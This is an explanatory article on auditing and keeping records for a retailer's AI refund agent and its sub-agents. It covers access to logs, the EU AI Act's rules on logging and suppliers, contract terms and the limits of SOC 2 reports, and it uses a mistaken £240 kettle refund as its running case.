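A false alarm at the first stage delays one customer instead of stopping the service. The software needs permission only to hold refunds, so an attacker who took it over could delay them but couldn't move money. Held refunds still take staff time, though. At three minutes each, 118 a day would take a clerk almost six hours, and 484 a day would take about 24.

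Microsoft Entra supports only part of this. Administrators can block agents based on a low, medium or high risk rating, and can test the policy in report-only mode first. But blocking is the only response Microsoft lists for agent identities, so the retailer would have to build a way to hold a single refund into its own gateway, which can read the amount and the order number.

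## Who has a right to the records

A clerk deciding whether to release a held refund may need records that belong to another company. In the kettle case, the returns-checking firm had logged the catalogue call behind the £240 refund, but the retailer had no right to read the log.

Suppose the retailer asks the customer to pay back £200 and she disputes that she owes it. Four parties might now want to see the records:

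| Who asks | Where a right could come from | What they would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Its contracts with suppliers | Its own logs and the payment company's refund entry, but not the returns-checking firm's log |
| Customer | Data protection law | Her messages, her order, the refund and perhaps the verdict on her claim |
| Auditor | Whoever hires her | Whatever that company can obtain |
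| Regulator | Legislation, if it covers this agent | Whatever the law allows it to demand |

In the EU and the UK, a customer can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. That copy might show that a sub-agent approved £240 but not which catalogue it consulted, because the price of six kettles isn't information about her. A court could order the companies to disclose more, but few people would sue over £200.

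The returns-checking firm can refuse to show the records to an auditor hired by the retailer for the same reasons it can refuse the retailer, even though the auditor may be better at reading logs.

### The EU's rules on logs

Most of the EU AI Act's detailed rules about records apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the providers are based (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. The retailer built its own harness, so it would probably be both provider and deployer.

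| Article | Who must act | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| 25 | Provider and suppliers | Agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months, and monitor the system |
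| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |

Article 12 specifies what the logs are for but mostly not what they must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the legal text, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Only systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, have a minimum list of fields: the start and end of each use, the database the system checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list would have put both the catalogue and the clerk on record in the kettle refund.

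For other systems, companies have to work out which fields to record from their own risk assessment, as aai-institute explains in a guide to record-keeping. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual fields, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures there come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. The clerk who approved £240 without seeing the order's value is a good example. Courts do not have to accept the paper's reading of Article 12.

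Technical standards were meant to settle such details, and they are late. The delay was one reason for European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July and moved several dates:

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in products regulated under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
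| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Commission wanted the postponed dates to depend on when the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

Many agents may remain exempt for longer, because the rules cover a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Suppliers often replace the model behind an agent, so whether the rules cover an older agent may depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

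artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the starting date for the duty to report, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so it's unclear whether the duty can bind anyone before December 2027.

### Most business agents are not high-risk

The refund agent almost certainly falls outside all five articles. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include credit scoring but not the refund of a kettle. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts most AI in the Act's lowest category, minimal risk.

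Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers of chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. The retailer's customer therefore has a right to know that an agent handled her complaint, but this rule doesn't entitle her to see the agent's log.

If the retailer built a second agent from the same parts to screen job applicants, that agent would probably be high-risk. The retailer could then have extensive logging duties for the screening agent and none for the first, even though both use the same gateway. Buying a general-purpose agent to do the screening wouldn't avoid those duties, because the European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

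The original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. It does not have to provide these if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer should check the terms for this restriction before it lets the agent handle job applications.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that these aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

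### "Under their control"

Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Neither article defines control, which matters a great deal when several companies run an agent. Suppose the hiring agent sends each applicant's qualifications to an outside firm's sub-agent for checking. The retailer's position would probably be this:

| Log | Under the retailer's control? |
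|---|---|
| Harness and gateway logs | Yes |
| Logs that the retailer can switch on in its cloud account | Probably, once it has switched them on |
| The cloud company's internal logs | Probably not |
| The model company's copies of prompts | Probably not |
| The outside firm's log of its sub-agent's work | No, unless a contract gives the retailer access |

The retailer could keep everything in the first two rows for six months, comply with both articles, and still have no record of why the sub-agent rejected an applicant. The outside firm has its own duty to keep logs only if it is the provider or deployer of a high-risk system. That seems likely for a tool that judges applicants, but not for an ordinary database the tool consults.

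*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) reports that providers typically can't obtain logs generated inside a service they call through an API. With cloud services, they may have partial access or none.

The Commission's guidelines on a different part of the Act could widen the gap. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), they treat a company as a deployer if it takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, which "does not necessarily require technical control". If the same reading applies to Article 26, a company can be responsible for an agent without controlling any of its logs. The wording may even give companies a reason to leave their logs with a platform, because they have fewer logs to keep if they control fewer.

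Article 12 narrows the gap somewhat. It requires a provider to build a system whose logs make its operation traceable, and the provider would struggle to show that if the most important decision took place in a part it couldn't log. But Article 12 concerns the system's design and doesn't entitle the retailer to the log entry for one applicant.

Default retention periods may also be too short for logs the retailer does control. The AWS default of 90 days and the Microsoft default of 180 days, both described earlier, would fall short of six months, which is 181 to 184 days depending on the months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that smaller deployers tend to lack.

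### What suppliers must agree to

Article 25 is the Act's main remedy for missing supplier records. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Volunteers who maintain a free, open-source orchestration framework are exempt, but a company that releases a general-purpose model under an open licence is not.

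The Omnibus made breaches of this duty finable under the Act, in the same band as breaches of the transparency rules. The maximum fine for those is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq. The new entry covers "providers and operators", a term that doesn't clearly include a company that only supplies a component. A regulator could probably fine the retailer for having no agreement, but might not be able to fine the payment company for refusing to sign one.

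It's also unclear how far up the supply chain the duty goes. Schnurr recommends limiting it to suppliers that contract directly with the provider for the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect what it needed from its own suppliers. For the hiring agent, the retailer would ask the outside firm, and the firm would ask whoever runs its database of qualifications.

His best argument is that an agent may call a web service for the first time while running, and the service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The two companies can therefore hardly sign an agreement beforehand. Applying the duty to every such service would also spread rules meant for high-risk AI across much of the internet.

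But if the outside firm never asked its database supplier for logs, it has none to pass along the chain of contracts. Schnurr accepts that Article 25 largely does not cover these earlier contracts. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how much suppliers must disclose. The publisher states that its research is independent and that the companies are not responsible for the contents.

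Even a supplier with a clear duty doesn't have to grant every request. On Schnurr's reading, a request must be necessary to meet a specific obligation under the Act, and the case for it is stronger the more the supplier's part affects the system's risks. A request for the entry that led to an applicant's rejection would easily meet this test, but a request for the firm's whole log would not.

The Commission may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that, as of December 2025, the Commission planned guidance for 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Omnibus now calls for guidelines on both Article 25 and Article 26.

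### What a regulator can ask for

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system within 15 days of learning about it. The provider has 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for the most disruptive incidents. The first report can be incomplete, so a provider can file it while still waiting for a supplier's log.

The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A retailer that rushed to replace a faulty sub-agent could break this rule, so it should save the old version and its records first. But the article does not require suppliers to help with the investigation, and Schnurr concludes that they have to help only as far as Article 25 covers it.

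An overpaid refund is not a serious incident under the AI Act, but a hiring agent's rejection of applicants because of their ethnicity could be, since the term includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The body that enforces equality law could then ask the authority supervising the Act for the records, and the authority could request them from the provider or deployer. The Omnibus limits these requests to information created or kept under the Act. If nobody was required to keep the relevant log, the equality body needs another legal power to obtain it.

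Which authority supervises an agent also depends on who made its parts. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group developed both. National authorities usually supervise agents assembled from several companies' parts, such as the retailer's. They may need evidence from a model company supervised by a different authority.

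### Auditing a developer or a deployment

Some American state laws focus on companies that develop the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents to the state.

Scrutiny of this kind can show whether a model company tests for dangerous capabilities and follows its own safety policy. An auditor of the retailer's deployment would check whether the agent's refunds stayed within the rules and whether a clerk approved the large ones. The model company's records don't show either, so even a perfect result for that company wouldn't help settle the customer's dispute over her £240.

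Conversely, a year of correct refunds is no evidence about whether the model could help someone write malware. A retailer should use a model company's audit report to choose a supplier, not to explain what its own agent did.

### What a contract can secure

For an agent that isn't high-risk, contracts are usually the retailer's only route to its suppliers' records. Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends without being asked from information that it supplies on request, and a contract needs both. These terms would have helped with the kettle:

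| Term | What the retailer should ask for | Effect in the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Log export | Every entry for one claim, within a few days of a request | The retailer sees the catalogue call |
| Retention | Logs kept for as long as customers can dispute a refund | The entry still exists |
| Notice of changes | A warning before a new model, tool or data source goes live | The retailer can rerun its test claim |
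| Audit right | Access for an independent auditor if a dispute continues | Someone outside the firm checks the "one-off error" |
| Suppliers' suppliers | The same terms in the firm's own contracts | The catalogue company has to help too |

The retailer can probably negotiate such terms with a small returns-checking firm. It has much less bargaining power with a large cloud or model company and will usually have to accept the published terms, which vary a good deal. Google, for example, warns customers before it retires a version of its content filter, while Microsoft apparently publishes no change log for its own. OpenAI's terms let it keep prompts for a time to detect abuse, but that doesn't entitle the customer to get them back.

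Large providers also tend to answer audit requests with reports from auditors they have already hired. This is partly reasonable, since a company with 100,000 customers can't let each of them inspect its data centres, and one good inspection may be more useful than many hurried ones. But the provider's auditor chose her questions before the retailer had a dispute, so her report may not cover what the retailer needs to know.

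### What a SOC 2 report covers

The best-known report of this kind is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. It always covers security, and the company can add any of availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

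A Type 2 report on the returns-checking firm might show that only four employees could edit the log and that the firm reviewed their access every quarter. That would make the retailer more confident in any extract it received, but the report would not show why the sub-agent answered "approve, £240".

One reason is that accountants test samples. Suppose the firm handles the retailer's 2,000 claims a day for six months, about 364,000 in all, and the accountant examines 40 at random. The chance that the kettle claim is among them is about one in 9,100. Even if it were, she would check whether the firm followed its stated procedure, which may have been to accept whatever price the catalogue returned.

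The report can also leave out the firm's own suppliers, such as the catalogue company, and it often lists controls that the firm assumes the customer operates. If one of these is "customers review unusual approvals" and the retailer has never done so, the firm can have a clean report even though nobody reviews those approvals. The retailer should read the description of the system, the exceptions the accountant found and the list of customer controls before it relies on the opinion at the front.

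### Why suppliers refuse, and what they could offer instead

The returns-checking firm said it kept its log closed to protect other clients' claims and the details of its fraud checks. Both reasons are legitimate. The retailer's competitors may be among those clients, and a customer who learned how the checks worked could get around them.

Schnurr adds trade secrets, such as source code and model weights. He also notes that performance figures can help a supplier's competitors and that details of security weaknesses can help attackers. Answering questions also costs money, particularly when a supplier's many customers all send broad requests. The AI Act protects some of these interests, so a retailer with a high-risk agent would still have to deal with them.

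None of these reasons justifies withholding everything. Schnurr suggests matching the method of sharing to the sensitivity of the information:

- The supplier publishes general facts, such as what its tool is for and which version the description covers.
- It shares more sensitive or customer-specific information directly with the customer, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
- It shows the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party, which checks it and reports the result.

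The firm could send the retailer only the entry for the kettle claim, with the fraud scores removed. Even if the firm signed the extract, the retailer would still not know whether the catalogue had gone wrong only once.

An independent auditor could settle that question. She would read the whole log at the firm's office, search for claims where the approved amount exceeded the order's value, and give the retailer a list of its own affected orders. The retailer would never see another client's claim or a fraud rule. It would have to trust the auditor, so the two companies should choose her together and agree in advance who pays.

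Article 25 doesn't provide for this arrangement, because it describes information going to the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr thinks that companies can set up a trusted third party by contract, but that sending information to a regulator instead of the provider would need official guidance. The retailer can write the auditor into its contract with the returns-checking firm now, whether or not its agent is high-risk. This will be easier before the next dispute, while the firm still wants the retailer's business and has nothing to hide.
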